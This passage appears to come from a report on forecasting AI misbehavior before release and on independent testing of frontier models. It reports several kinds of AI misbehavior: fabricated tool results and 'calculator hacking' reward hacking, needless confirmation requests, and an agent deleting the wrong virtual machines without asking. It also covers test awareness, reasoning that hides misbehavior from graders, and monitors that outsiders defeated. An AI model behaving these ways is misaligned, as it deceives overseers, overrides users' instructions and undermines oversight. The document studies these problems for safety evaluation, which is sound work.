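1. Choose user messages at random from Y's recent traffic. For each one, keep the conversation up to that message and delete everything after it, including Y's reply.
2. Have X write the next reply, with software and tools as close as possible to those of the live product.
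3. Run an automated audit of the new replies to look for kinds of misbehavior that nobody has listed yet.
4. Add any new kinds to the list and freeze a *grader* for each kind. A grader is a model with fixed instructions for labeling replies, and the share of replies it flags is the forecast.
5. After X's release, run the same graders on X's real traffic and compare the results with the forecasts.

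For each kind of misbehavior, this produces two rates:

**r(X→Y) = share of X's replies that the grader flags when X answers messages from Y's traffic**

**r(X) = share of X's replies that the grader flags in X's own traffic after release**

The first rate is the forecast of the second. To express how far apart any two rates r₁ and r₂ are, the researchers used an error factor:

**error factor = max(r₁/r₂, r₂/r₁)**

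If the real rate is 10 per 100,000 replies, forecasts of 15 and 6.7 both have an error factor of 1.5. A perfect forecast has a factor of 1.

Freezing the graders stops a developer from adjusting them until the forecast and the outcome agree, but it doesn't make them accurate. If a grader misses half of all cases both before and after release, the forecast can match the measured rate exactly while the true rate is twice as high.

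The study used about 1.3 million conversations with GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 between August 2025 and March 2026. All came from users who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. The researchers removed identifying information and excluded temporary chats, conversations with attached files, and ChatGPT Enterprise traffic. The forecasts therefore describe only part of ChatGPT's use.

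The researchers tracked 20 categories of behavior for GPT-5.4. Eleven concerned forbidden or harmful content, such as harassment. The other nine mostly concerned dishonesty, such as inventing a tool's results.

### How accurate the forecasts were

Williams and colleagues compared the simulation with two simpler forecasts:

- **No change.** The new model will misbehave as often as the old one did.
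- **Difficult prompts.** OpenAI's regular release tests include real conversations chosen because earlier models misbehaved in them. The change in score from one model to the next gives a direction. To get rates as well, the researchers fitted a line for each category to the scores and real rates of three earlier models, which is very little data.

OpenAI reports that the simulation's forecasts were off by a median factor of 1.5 across the three model changes. Forecast and actual rates also had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale, but a high correlation is easy to get here. Some kinds of misbehavior were more than 100 times as common as others, so any method that can roughly separate common kinds from rare ones will produce one.

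A developer may mainly want to know which problems will get worse. In 13 cases, the rate of some kind of forbidden content changed by a factor of at least 1.5. The simulation correctly predicted the direction of the change in 12 of them, and the difficult prompts did so in 7. The simulation was wrong only about sexual content in GPT-5.2, where it predicted a fall but the rate rose from 53 to 89 per 100,000 replies.

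The simulation's lead depends partly on one category, extremism. No model failed any of the difficult prompts in that category, so the models' scores were tied and indicated no direction, which accounts for three of the difficult prompts' six misses. Without extremism, the simulation was right in 9 of 10 cases and the difficult prompts in 7 of 10.

The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers want to predict how often AI models will fail* mentions 20 categories and then reports that the simulation was right 92 percent of the time. That figure comes from the 12 of 13 cases and covers only the nine categories that the difficult prompts also measured. For large changes in all the tracked categories, the simulation was right 84 percent of the time.

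Overall, the simulation predicted GPT-5.4's behavior no better than assuming it would behave like GPT-5.2. The researchers registered their first forecasts on March 6, 2026, before GPT-5.4's release. After the release, they made the simulation more realistic and registered new forecasts on April 20, a day before anyone on the team looked at the outcomes. They then found and corrected two errors, both of which had favored the simulation.

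| Forecasts | Categories where the simulation beat "no change" | p-value | Categories where it beat the difficult prompts | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 6, before release | 11 of 20 | 0.64 | 7 of 9 | 0.13 |
| April 20, outcomes unseen | 12 of 20 | 0.20 | 8 of 9 | 0.006 |
| Final, after corrections | 11 of 20 | 0.66 | 6 of 9 | 0.047 |

The p-value is the chance of a result at least this favorable if the simulation had no real advantage. The pre-release forecasts show no clear advantage over either alternative. Williams and colleagues say the final result against the difficult prompts should not count as confirmation, because they made the corrections after seeing the outcomes.

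The p-values come from average scores, in which common misbehavior counts for more. If *q* is the actual rate and *f* the forecast, the penalty for a wrong forecast of a rare behavior is approximately:

**penalty = q × ln(q/f) − q + f**

The table shows some of the best and worst forecasts, in cases per 100,000 replies.

| Behavior | GPT-5.2, actual | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, actual |
|---|---|---|---|
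| Misstating or inventing tool results | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Asking for needless confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Hateful content | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Encouraging emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
| Presenting as true what its reasoning treats as untrue | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

False claims about tools tripled, and the simulation predicted this almost exactly. A forecast of no change would have missed the increase. But the simulation also predicted that fabricated facts would fall by half, and they became more common. That forecast was off by a factor of only 2.5, but its penalty was about 104 per 100,000 replies. This was higher than the penalty of about 73 for calculator hacking, where the forecast was off by a factor of 21, because calculator hacking was rarer.

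The simulation did better where behavior changed most. It beat a forecast of no change in 8 of the 11 categories whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, and in 3 of the other 9. However, a developer doesn't know in advance which categories will change. Looking only at those 11 categories also favors the simulation, because a forecast of no change is off by at least that factor in all of them. The method is therefore more useful for warning of large changes than for estimating every rate precisely.

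**Later forecasts.** OpenAI has continued to use the method but has had trouble with the final step, checking the forecasts. The *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) called the system experimental and warned of sometimes significant bias. Less than three months later, the *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) said OpenAI could not fairly check its GPT-5.5 forecasts because it had since changed the simulation too much. OpenAI promised to prioritize such checks. The safety and alignment sections of the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) contain no check of the GPT-5.6 forecasts for ChatGPT.

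A forecast is only another test result unless someone checks it against real use. Developers could probably make that check possible by keeping the old graders and running them on the new model's traffic, even after building better ones.

### Calculator hacking, found once and then underestimated

A model that uses its browser as a calculator while pretending to search the web may well answer correctly, so a test that checks only answers could miss the deception. OpenAI considers this behavior a form of reward hacking, in which a model earns credit without doing what its developers wanted.

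The behavior first appeared in GPT-5.1 and was the only significant new kind of misalignment that the researchers knew of in the ChatGPT traffic they studied. Nobody had a test for it before that release. The researchers later had GPT-5.1 answer messages from GPT-5's traffic, and the automated audit found the behavior in the new replies. GPT-5's own conversations did not contain it, but users had already asked the kinds of questions that triggered it in GPT-5.1.

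The researchers conclude that the audit would have revealed calculator hacking before GPT-5.1's release. That is plausible, but they already knew about the behavior when they ran the audit, and it was relatively common. They call the result limited evidence of how well the audit detects new problems.

For GPT-5.4, the method's forecast of how often a behavior would occur was badly wrong, even though the behavior was already known. It became about three times as common as it had been in GPT-5.2, while the forecast suggested that it had almost disappeared. A developer that relied on this forecast might have stopped working on a problem that was getting worse.

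**Where the error came from.** The researchers traced this miss mainly to the simulated environment rather than to a change in traffic. After GPT-5.4's release, they could separate the two causes by replaying GPT-5.4's own traffic with GPT-5.4. In general terms:

**r(X→Y) / r(X) = [r(X→Y) / r(X→X)] × [r(X→X) / r(X)]**

The first bracket measures the effect of traffic, because the model and the simulation stay the same and only the source of the conversations changes. The second measures the effect of the simulated environment, because the model and the type of traffic stay the same. The two effects can cancel out. If different traffic halves the forecast and the simulated environment doubles it, the forecast will be right by luck.

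An error from the simulated environment is more encouraging than one from mispredicting what users will ask, because the simulation is easier to improve. But a developer can't measure the environment's effect on a new model before release, because the calculation requires that model's real traffic.

The closest substitute is to test the simulation on the old model. For GPT-5.6, OpenAI replayed GPT-5.5's traffic with GPT-5.5 and compared the result with what GPT-5.5 had actually done. The median error factor was 1.2 for forbidden content and 1.5 for misaligned behavior. Several of the misaligned-behavior errors were too large to be due to chance.

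OpenAI also began to forecast relative changes by comparing two simulations:

**forecast change = r(X→Y) / r(Y→Y)**

The error cancels if the simulation halves the rate for both models, but not if it affects the new model's behavior more than the old one's. OpenAI used this method to predict that GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest GPT-5.6 model, would produce 40 percent more forbidden sexual content than GPT-5.5 and misrepresent its finished work about 30 percent less often. The company used a lenient significance test and did not correct for checking many categories. With 20 categories, such a test could flag about two by chance.

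The GPT-5.6 simulation showed no calculator hacking. After the GPT-5.4 forecast, only a check of real traffic could make that convincing.

Misbehavior rates also change while a model is in use. Williams and colleagues found that the typical variation within one model's period of use was larger than the typical change from one model to the next. OpenAI's updates to the models' standing instructions explain some of that variation within a single model's use. The researchers had sampled conversations from long periods to get broad coverage, but later concluded that the most recent traffic might give better forecasts.

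### Simulated tools for coding agents

A chat reply is easy to replay because it usually changes nothing outside the conversation, but replaying an agent's work on live systems could cause the damage that the test is meant to predict.

Williams and colleagues instead had a second model play the part of the tools. When the agent issued a command, this simulator wrote what the real tool would probably have returned. The researchers tried it on about 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI employees and gave the simulator four aids:

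- **The original session.** If the new agent issues the same command as the old one, it gets the same result. This also reproduces tool failures, which often lead agents to misbehave.
- **The code as it was at the time.** The simulator can run commands in an isolated copy if they don't need outside systems.
- **Past commands and results.** A searchable database shows what a tool's output normally looks like.
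- **Read-only access to online services.** The simulator can look things up but not change them.

To test the simulator's realism, the researchers showed a judge model two endings of the same session, one real and one simulated, and asked which was real. The judge picked the simulated ending 11.6 percent of the time without the aids and 49.5 percent of the time with all four, close to the 50 percent expected from guessing.

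This shows that the simulated results look plausible to one model, but they could still be wrong. In a more direct check, GPT-5.4 replayed its own sessions and showed misaligned behavior at roughly the same rates as in the real ones.

The simulations were easier to spot for later models. The judge picked the simulated ending 42 percent of the time for GPT-5.6 Sol and 42.6 percent for GPT-6 Astra. The judge was a newer model by then, which may explain the difference. New agents may also take different paths from the recorded ones, so the simulator can rely less on the original session.

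OpenAI rates misaligned behavior on a scale from 0 to 4. Severity 3 is behavior that a reasonable user would probably not expect and would strongly object to, such as deleting cloud data without permission. Severity 4 is behavior that forms part of a broader misaligned plan.

The simulation predicted that GPT-5.6 Sol would reach severity 3 more often than GPT-5.5. OpenAI saw a similar increase when it monitored employees' real use of the model. In one real case, a user told the agent to delete three virtual machines. When it couldn't find them, it ran the cleanup on three others without asking.

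This agreement is the best evidence that simulated tools can predict how agents behave in real use. But OpenAI said only that the real increase was similar in size. Some of the replayed sessions also came from employees using an early version of GPT-5.6 Sol, so the forecast was not based purely on the old model's traffic.

OpenAI replayed 54,218 coding tasks for GPT-6 Astra. Astra's replies received 34 flags at severity 3 or above, compared with 73 for GPT-5.6 Sol. The difference is unlikely to be due to chance, but there are two other reasons to doubt that Astra's real behavior improved as much.

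Astra's written reasoning showed awareness of being tested in 9.6 percent of the replayed tasks, compared with 2.8 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol and 0.76 percent in the original traffic, which came from several models. Replayed coding sessions may therefore be easier to recognize than replayed chats, which models have labeled as tests about as rarely as they have real chats. When OpenAI excluded every task in which either model showed awareness, Astra still had about 57 percent fewer severity-3 flags than Sol. Excluding those tasks can't correct for awareness that the models did not write down.

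The graders also depend on the model's written reasoning, and OpenAI found that Astra's reasoning reveals misbehavior less often than that of earlier models. Flags may therefore have dropped partly because the graders missed more misbehavior.

To test whether its audit for GPT-5.5 would detect a new kind of misbehavior, OpenAI removed one known category at a time from its monitor's instructions. The monitor still gave 95 percent of the severity-3 cases a rating of at least 2, but it rated fewer than half of them at 3. According to OpenAI, staff at the time mainly reviewed cases rated 3 or 4, so a new and serious kind of misbehavior could turn up in a simulation without anyone reading the transcript. OpenAI was developing further checks for unusual cases with lower ratings.

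### A version for outsiders

Outside testers don't have ChatGPT's private records, so Williams and colleagues also tried the method on WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations. Its creators gathered them in 2023 and 2024 by giving people free access to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 if they agreed to share their chats. Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 each rewrite the last reply in 100,000 of these conversations.

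Estimates based on WildChat were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for those based on recent private data. They correctly predicted which of two models would misbehave more in 63.9 percent of comparisons, which is better than chance. WildChat can give outsiders a rough idea of which problems are common, but it would not reliably detect a moderate change between models.

Outsiders usually can't read a model's full reasoning either, and some graders rely on it to identify deception. Without the reasoning, the average error factor for misaligned behavior rose from 2.5 to 3.1, though the difference could be due to chance.

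These results may overstate how well WildChat predicts the behavior of other companies' models. WildChat's users were talking to OpenAI's chatbots, so their messages may resemble ChatGPT traffic more than they resemble a competitor's. An outsider would need access to the new model before its release and the company's data afterward to check the forecast. The researchers encourage other developers to measure how well public data predicts the behavior of their own models.

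### Staged release and live trials

In a replay, nobody responds to the new model, so a company has to let some people use it to see how they react.

In a *staged release*, a company starts with a small group of users and widens access if nothing goes wrong. OpenAI collected feedback on real tasks from nearly 200 early-access partners before releasing GPT-5.5. It released GPT-5.6 over several weeks, and the blogger thezvi wrote in *GPT-5.6* that only users approved by the White House had access at first.

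OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in stages, starting inside the company. It required the model to pass alignment tests before internal use, then restricted that use for a time before letting employees widely use the model as a coding agent. The model next went to a limited set of organizations, and ChatGPT's paying users were due to get it within days, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s new model aces the benchmarks* (2026). OpenAI planned to give a group of testers access to the model's most advanced cybersecurity abilities first.

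A staged release can reveal failures that a replay can't, because early users do real work and adapt to the new model. But companies often choose these users because they are skilled or unlikely to misuse the model, which makes them a poor sample of the public. A stage that lasts only days also leaves little time for slow changes to appear.

In a *live trial*, or A/B test, one randomly chosen group of ordinary users gets the old model while another gets the new one during the same weeks, so changes in traffic affect both groups equally. The trial of the flattering GPT-4o update failed because OpenAI measured what users liked. A company could instead run the graders from deployment simulation on conversations from both groups.

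A live trial has to be large to detect uncommon misbehavior. Suppose the old model misbehaves in 10 of every 100,000 replies and the new one in 20. A company would need about 235,000 replies from each model to have an 80 percent chance of detecting this difference at the usual 5 percent significance level. The new model would have given real people about 47 bad replies during that trial. A replay can use just as many conversations without showing anyone the bad replies.

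| Method | Do people respond to the new model? | Who could it harm? | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replayed chats | No | Nobody, if the company protects users' privacy | Tests one reply to messages meant for the old model |
| Replayed agent sessions | No | Few people, if the simulator contains the agent | Tool results may be wrong |
| Public conversations | No | Nobody new | Conversations are old and may not be typical |
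| Staged release | Yes | Early users and people their agents affect | Early users are rarely typical |
| Live trial | Yes | Ordinary users in the trial | Needs many replies and a good measure of harm |

It makes sense to start with a replay, which can reveal an obvious problem before the model reaches anyone. A small release can then test what the replay leaves out.

### New uses, adaptation and rare disasters

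Traffic from an old model can't show how people will use abilities that the model lacked. On September 29, 2026, OpenAI launched "dots", always-on agents that run on GPT-6 Astra and have their own cloud computers and browsers. Developers would learn little about how people use such agents from records of ordinary chats and coding sessions. Williams and colleagues warn that their results don't show the method can handle a sudden change in model capabilities. A staged release provides some evidence about new uses, but only those that the first users think of.

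Replays of ordinary traffic stop after one reply, so they can't show how a user and a new model change each other over weeks. Developers can partly fill this gap with simulated users who respond to whatever the model writes. In OpenAI's deliberately difficult tests of this kind, the share of unsafe replies about mental health fell from 18 percent for GPT-5.5 to 0.9 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. The replay predicted a drop of only about 40 percent, from 0.03 to 0.02 percent of replies. Both tests suggest an improvement, but using the difficult one to estimate its size for ordinary users would greatly exaggerate it. Neither test can show how real people's beliefs or habits change.

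OpenAI does not expect its simulations to measure behavior that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages. Williams and colleagues suggest including a larger share of the riskiest conversations than real traffic contains, then correcting the results for the difference. For example, if a risky type of conversation makes up 0.1 percent of real traffic but half of the test, each failure in those conversations should count 1/500 as much as it would in a random sample.

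This helps only if testers know which conversations are risky and the old traffic contains some of them. It would not reveal a disaster that depends on a new tool or an unforeseen use. A staged release may also miss one, because a small first group of users usually produces far fewer conversations than a company can replay. OpenAI therefore still runs tests in which people or models try to provoke the most serious failures directly.

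## What makes a tester independent, and do AI evaluators qualify?

OpenAI can test an unreleased model on real conversations because it holds the records. It also writes the graders and decides which results to publish, so everyone else has to trust what it reports. An independent tester could reduce the need for that trust, but AI companies call very different arrangements "independent", from a few days' access before a launch to several months inside the company's offices. American defense law sets a more exact standard for independence.

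### Seven questions from defense law

Two sections of Title 10 of the U.S. Code contain most of the rules on tester independence. Section 139 establishes the director of the operational test office (DOT&E), and Section 4171 governs operational tests of major weapons. Together they answer seven questions about a tester.

| Question | Answer in defense law |
|---|---|
| Who appoints and removes the tester? | The President appoints the director with the Senate's consent, and must give Congress the reasons for any removal |
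| Who pays? | The weapon program pays for the test, but the director must approve the planned funding |
| Who chooses the tests? | The military services plan them, and the director must approve each plan in writing |
| What can the tester see? | Any Pentagon records the director considers necessary, and the director can send observers to any operational test |
| Who receives the report? | The Secretary of Defense, other senior officials and the defense committees of Congress |
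| Who can suppress it? | Nobody. The Secretary may add comments, but Congress must get the same report |
| May the maker's staff take part? | Only in the roles they would have when troops use the weapon in combat |

The program under test pays for the test, but this doesn't automatically make the tester dependent. Whether the maker can withhold the money matters more, and the director's approval of the funding makes that harder. Similarly, an AI evaluator could accept a company's fee and remain fairly independent, provided the company could not cut the fee after a bad result.

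All seven questions concern control over the test. A tester could meet every one of these conditions and still run an unrealistic test.

### How the Pentagon's office shrank under the same law

In May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth reorganized DOT&E without changing these rules. GAO audited the effects from January to June 2026. According to Military Times (2026), the audit found that Hegseth had ordered the office to cut its authorized civilian positions from 126 to 30. He also eliminated all but one of its senior executive posts and ended its contractor support within seven days.

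The office's oversight list fell from 265 programs in fiscal 2024 to 173 in fiscal 2025. By February 2026, the list included only 15 of roughly 110 active programs on the *middle tier of acquisition*, a fast track that skips some of the usual steps in buying a weapon.

The cuts don't explain all of this. Some programs left the list because they had finished testing, merged with others or ended. The fast track also falls outside the office's formal mandate, although the office received $10.6 million in fiscal 2024 to expand its oversight there.

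The director can still demand any record and send any report to Congress, but a smaller office can't use those powers as often. Section 139 requires sufficient staff but doesn't set a number. The officers who assess individual weapons told GAO that they now had more programs to cover, often outside their expertise, and that electronic warfare was a particular gap. The office's deputy directors also lost a rank roughly equal to a two-star general's, which had helped them deal with the military services.

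News reports give different figures for the cut, mostly because they count different things. The figure of 126 is for authorized positions, of which only 106 were filled at the time, according to Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026). Defense One's *Hegseth halves staff of Pentagon's testing-oversight office*, written when the order came out, counted 94 employees before the cut and 45 after it (30 civilians and 15 service members). That is a 52 percent cut in staff, while authorized civilian positions fell by 76 percent. The counts of 94 and 106 still don't match, perhaps because they cover different dates or kinds of staff.

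The office's 45 positions in September 2025 match the total in the original order. Military Times describes the later figure as a partial recovery, but it may simply include the 15 service members.

Hegseth wrote that an internal review had identified "redundant, non-essential, non-statutory functions", and he expected to save $300 million a year. A former senior defense official gave this view some support, telling Defense One that less-safe equipment was unlikely because the services run the tests and write the first evaluations. A change in testing standards would have been more worrying, but the order didn't appear to include one. However, Defense One also reported that former officials thought the office's second opinions might get worse.

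Congress created the office to give such second opinions, which always duplicate some work. The office's verdict on the Joint Light Tactical Vehicle differed from the one the Marine Corps program manager gave a few months later.

GAO found a higher risk that troops would receive weapons with undocumented faults, but no confirmed case. The warnings came partly from the office's own staff, who have an interest in keeping it large. But an office that examines fewer weapons will document fewer faults, so the lack of a confirmed case is weak reassurance.

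### Four arrangements for testing AI models

AI companies can likewise keep every written promise to outside testers and still give them too little time or too few people. Four current arrangements show how much the terms vary.

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a team from METR would have access similar to an employee's. In November 2026 OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four organizations that would work inside the company: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Government institutes in the United States and Britain also test models before release. Many other outside testers work under short contracts, and OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) includes excerpts from some of the company's contracts with them.

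| Question | METR at Anthropic | OpenAI's embedded assessors | Government institutes | OpenAI's short contracts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the testers? | Anthropic | OpenAI, which also approves Transluce's individual staff | Governments | OpenAI |
| Who pays? | METR raises its own funds, and AI companies give it free use of models | Transluce takes no payment, but OpenAI covers its computing costs | Taxpayers | OpenAI offers payment, which some testers decline |
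| Who chooses the tests? | METR, for its own assessments | Each organization, within a scope agreed with OpenAI | The institutes, within the access they get | Testers, for an agreed type of risk |
| What can they see? | Much of what an employee can | Selected models and records | Whatever the company agrees to share | Early or nearly final models, sometimes with fewer safeguards |
| Who receives the report? | The public | The public, and a board committee for Transluce's full version | The government and the company, and sometimes the public | OpenAI, and the public if OpenAI approves |
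| Who can suppress it? | Anthropic can redact parts but can't veto the report | OpenAI can ask for redactions and delays | It depends on the agreement | OpenAI, which must approve publication in writing |
| What part do the maker's staff play? | They provide information | They provide information under agreed rules | They supply the model | They supply the model and review the draft |

None of the four would meet the defense standard. The government institutes come closest on appointment and pay, and METR at Anthropic comes closest on access and publication, but all four depend on the developer's consent. Former METR researcher Lawrence Chan told Axios that companies provide access voluntarily, so testers "have to stay on their good side".

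### METR inside Anthropic

EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that six METR employees have company equipment and workspace at Anthropic. Anthropic's criteria for independence exclude evaluators who own shares in the company or depend on it financially. Anthropic's other evaluators get less access and more limited publication rights.

Three weeks after the announcement, METR published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which examines how far AI is speeding up Anthropic's research. The report isn't about alignment, but it shows how much a company can remove even without a veto. Anthropic could redact any non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR could still state its main conclusions about risk, disclose that Anthropic had made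 redactions, and describe in general terms what was missing.

A committee of the British Parliament then asked Anthropic about the redactions. In a letter dated December 4, White (2026), who heads Anthropic's UK and Ireland office, declined to provide the full report or the missing information. White said the information was commercially sensitive and could help other developers move faster, but accepted that withholding it "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work".

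Defense reports contain secrets too, but Congress's defense committees still receive them in full. No comparable outside body is entitled to METR's evidence. Readers of the November report therefore have to trust METR's judgment instead of Anthropic's, which is an improvement only if METR is independent.

Gyges (2026) makes the strongest objection to that in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, concluding that METR is not. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to AI company employees, and that it works in a shared research center that hosts some of those employees. Gyges argues that the rules for financial auditors would probably require METR to recuse itself. Gyges also considers METR too small for the job and points out that Anthropic can withdraw METR's access at any time.

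The most serious of these problems is that a tester can lose access after an unwelcome report. People who understand frontier models well enough to test them will often know people who build them, and disclosure helps readers allow for that, but it can't protect a tester's access. METR's fundraising gives it some protection. Its *Updates* lists commitments of around $71 million over six months of 2026, so METR could survive losing any one company's cooperation, although it could no longer do the same work there.

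Anthropic has given its managers less control over outside reviews of its risk reports. Since April 2026, its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate governance body, has been able to request these reviews and approve the choice of reviewers, according to Signal and Syntax (2026).

### OpenAI's embedded assessors

In September 2026 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised independent evaluators "employee-like access" to the company's systems. The agreements announced in November are narrower, and *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* states that Transluce's access is not at that level.

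Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, has six weeks to review OpenAI's alignment evaluations. Its staff can examine a few models, including at least one that OpenAI uses only internally, and read the models' unedited reasoning. They can ask for more access, but OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Transluce will report what it requested and what OpenAI refused.

The agreement also bars Transluce from publishing results about internal-only models, which is a significant gap because an internal research model carried out most of the Hugging Face attack. The full findings will go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. This resembles the defense rule that bad news must reach someone above the program, but unlike Congress, which is outside the Pentagon, the committee is part of OpenAI's own governance.

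The other three assignments differ in scope:

- **Apollo Research** has six people inside OpenAI for four months, according to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). They are investigating whether models try to undermine the company's control of them or of their successors.
- **METR** will look for misaligned behavior in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. It sets its own priorities within that run.
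- **Goodfire** studies the internal workings of models. OpenAI's researchers are the main audience for its findings.

Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that Goodfire's work seems closer to a contractor's than an independent tester's. The work may well help OpenAI fix problems, which is the purpose of developmental testing.

Apollo's terms show how detailed the restrictions can be. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, but not to remove a finding just because it is unfavorable. Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can disclose the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions.

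NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that if an employee whom OpenAI has not approved contacts Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. This rule might deter employees from reporting bad news. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, complained that none of the assessors can read OpenAI's internal messages, and said that conversations with employees show outsiders what they have missed.

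OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for such assessments and that assessors can ask to speak with other employees. It expects to deepen the relationships over time. Tomek Korbak had been OpenAI's technical contact for outside investigators of the Hugging Face attack before the company fired him. He called Altman's promise an "awkward overpromise" that OpenAI wanted to abandon quietly.

According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*, OpenAI also wants time to fix problems before assessors publish their findings. A delay is reasonable for a security flaw that attackers could exploit, but it is harder to justify for evidence of deception, because people might use the model for weeks without knowing what assessors had already found.

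### Government testers and short contracts

Developers can't choose who runs a government institute or cut its budget. But a government has its own interests, especially if it wants to use the models or help its AI industry. The Pentagon cuts also show that one official can order the removal of much of a government tester's staff.

Governments often test alongside private evaluators. In its answers to a survey by the nonprofit Future of Life Institute (2025), OpenAI named the American and British institutes together with METR, Apollo Research and Pattern Labs. It reported that outside assessors had received early versions of o3 as well as the final release candidates.

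That access could still be brief. METR raised concerns about the limited time it had to test o3 and o4-mini, according to TechCrunch's *OpenAI partner says it had relatively little time to test*. By July 2026, some testers were telling Axios that they had days for testing, down from weeks. Several testers often shared a single connection to the model and soon reached its usage limit.

A usage limit weakens the evidence. If it allows only 300 trials before a launch, then by the rule of three, even 300 trials without a failure can't exclude a failure rate of about 1 percent. Money also limits testing. Chris Canal, who runs the testing company EquiStamp, told Axios that a harder cybersecurity test would require unpublished software flaws, which cost $50,000 to $100,000 each.

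OpenAI's contract excerpts from November 2025 also gave the company more control over publication than the newer agreements do. Testers needed written approval before publishing anything. The outputs of unreleased models, the testers' own work and the terms of the contract all counted as the company's confidential information. Another excerpt, however, allowed researchers to publish noncommercial findings about publicly available versions of models without approval.

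No payment depended on the result, which removes the most obvious pressure. A tester might still worry about getting the next contract.

### What outsiders have found

Tests of monitoring systems provide the best examples of outsiders finding what a developer had missed. In early 2026, one METR employee spent three weeks trying to defeat some of the systems that Anthropic uses to monitor its internal agents, and discovered several new vulnerabilities. In October, METR described a similar three-week exercise at OpenAI, in which a METR employee and a Redwood Research employee also found several. Those findings are a reason for caution about OpenAI's statement in August that its current monitor would have caught the Hugging Face attack early.

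Outsiders have also found weaknesses in developers' arguments and methods. In a review published in May, METR (2026) agreed with the overall conclusion of Anthropic's report on the risks of automated research but judged that the report did not adequately support it. OpenAI changed an experiment on its open-weight gpt-oss models after outside reviewers identified gaps in the method.

In another case, Anthropic told the public in August 2026 that AI had made its research faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa (2026) reports in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that METR used the private version of Anthropic's report to calculate that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97. The public statement was accurate for that indicator, but METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. Anthropic knew its own figures, so the outside review helped because METR was free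 to describe them differently.

### Do developers know their systems best?

Companies can reply that their own staff understand the models, have far more computing power and can test all year. An outsider with a few days and a shared connection may only repeat what the developer has already done.

The reply has some merit. OpenAI asked outsiders to review the gpt-oss experiment because few organizations outside the major AI companies could have run it themselves. Access alone isn't enough, though. Irene Solaiman, policy chief at Hugging Face, also considers evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests important, according to EconoTimes.

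But the monitoring exercises took only one or two people three weeks. The testers had deep access and a narrow target, which suggests that an outsider's usefulness depends heavily on the terms a company offers. A company that allows only shallow tests can't fairly cite the results as evidence that outsiders add little.

These exercises don't prove that independence was the reason the testers found flaws. Nobody gave a fresh team of company employees the same three weeks and the same task, and such a team might have found similar flaws.

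The case for independence is stronger when the developer already knows about a problem, as happened with many weapons and, to some extent, with GPT-4o. An outsider then needs only to see what the developer has seen and be free to report it, and doesn't have to understand the system better than the developer does.

### Which outsiders see real use?

Independence would add most to alignment testing if outsiders could observe models in real use, but most current arrangements have them examine developmental tests or training. Under short contracts, they usually test a model just before release, in conditions they invent. Transluce is reviewing OpenAI's evaluations and transcripts from past training and evaluation runs, and METR's first assignment at OpenAI concerns a training run.

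Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of a finished model could not have caught the Hugging Face attack. It adds that many risks depend on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitors cover every use of a model. An outsider who receives only the model can't check those procedures.

A few arrangements do include real use, but inside the companies. One claim Apollo will assess is that OpenAI's models have not tried to subvert control during internal use. METR's team at Anthropic can use the company's internal tools. Earlier, METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* assessed the risks of agents working inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. All four companies gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' unedited reasoning. Except where its report noted otherwise,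 METR found that the companies' redactions removed nothing important to its conclusions, so companies that have a right to redact don't always remove the main evidence.

None of these arrangements covers ordinary users. OpenAI's list of materials for its embedded assessors includes model checkpoints, source code, training and evaluation data, and monitoring systems. It doesn't mention customers' conversations, which gave OpenAI its best forecasts of how ChatGPT would behave. Privacy is a good reason to restrict access to these conversations, though outsiders could run agreed graders on the company's computers and take away only the totals. Otherwise, outsiders must judge how models behave in public use from old public data, reported incidents and whatever the developer chooses to release.

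## How should the two kinds of testing be organized?

No current access arrangement lets outsiders watch ordinary users work with a released model. To change that, developers and regulators would have to decide when independent testers get involved, what a model must do before that, and how long a good result stays valid.

There are three basic designs. In a *gate*, a system must pass its developmental tests before operational testing begins. In a *loop*, a system that fails in realistic use goes back to the laboratory. In *continuous testing*, testers keep collecting evidence while people use the system, and its approval expires unless someone renews it. Test programs often combine these designs.

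### The gate

Defense programs traditionally put a gate between developmental and operational testing. Realistic tests are expensive and expose people to the system, so it makes sense to first remove the faults that cheaper tests can find. A gate also freezes the version being tested, so everyone knows which version passed, and one official has to answer for the decision to proceed. Operational testers receive a finished system and have no stake in its design.

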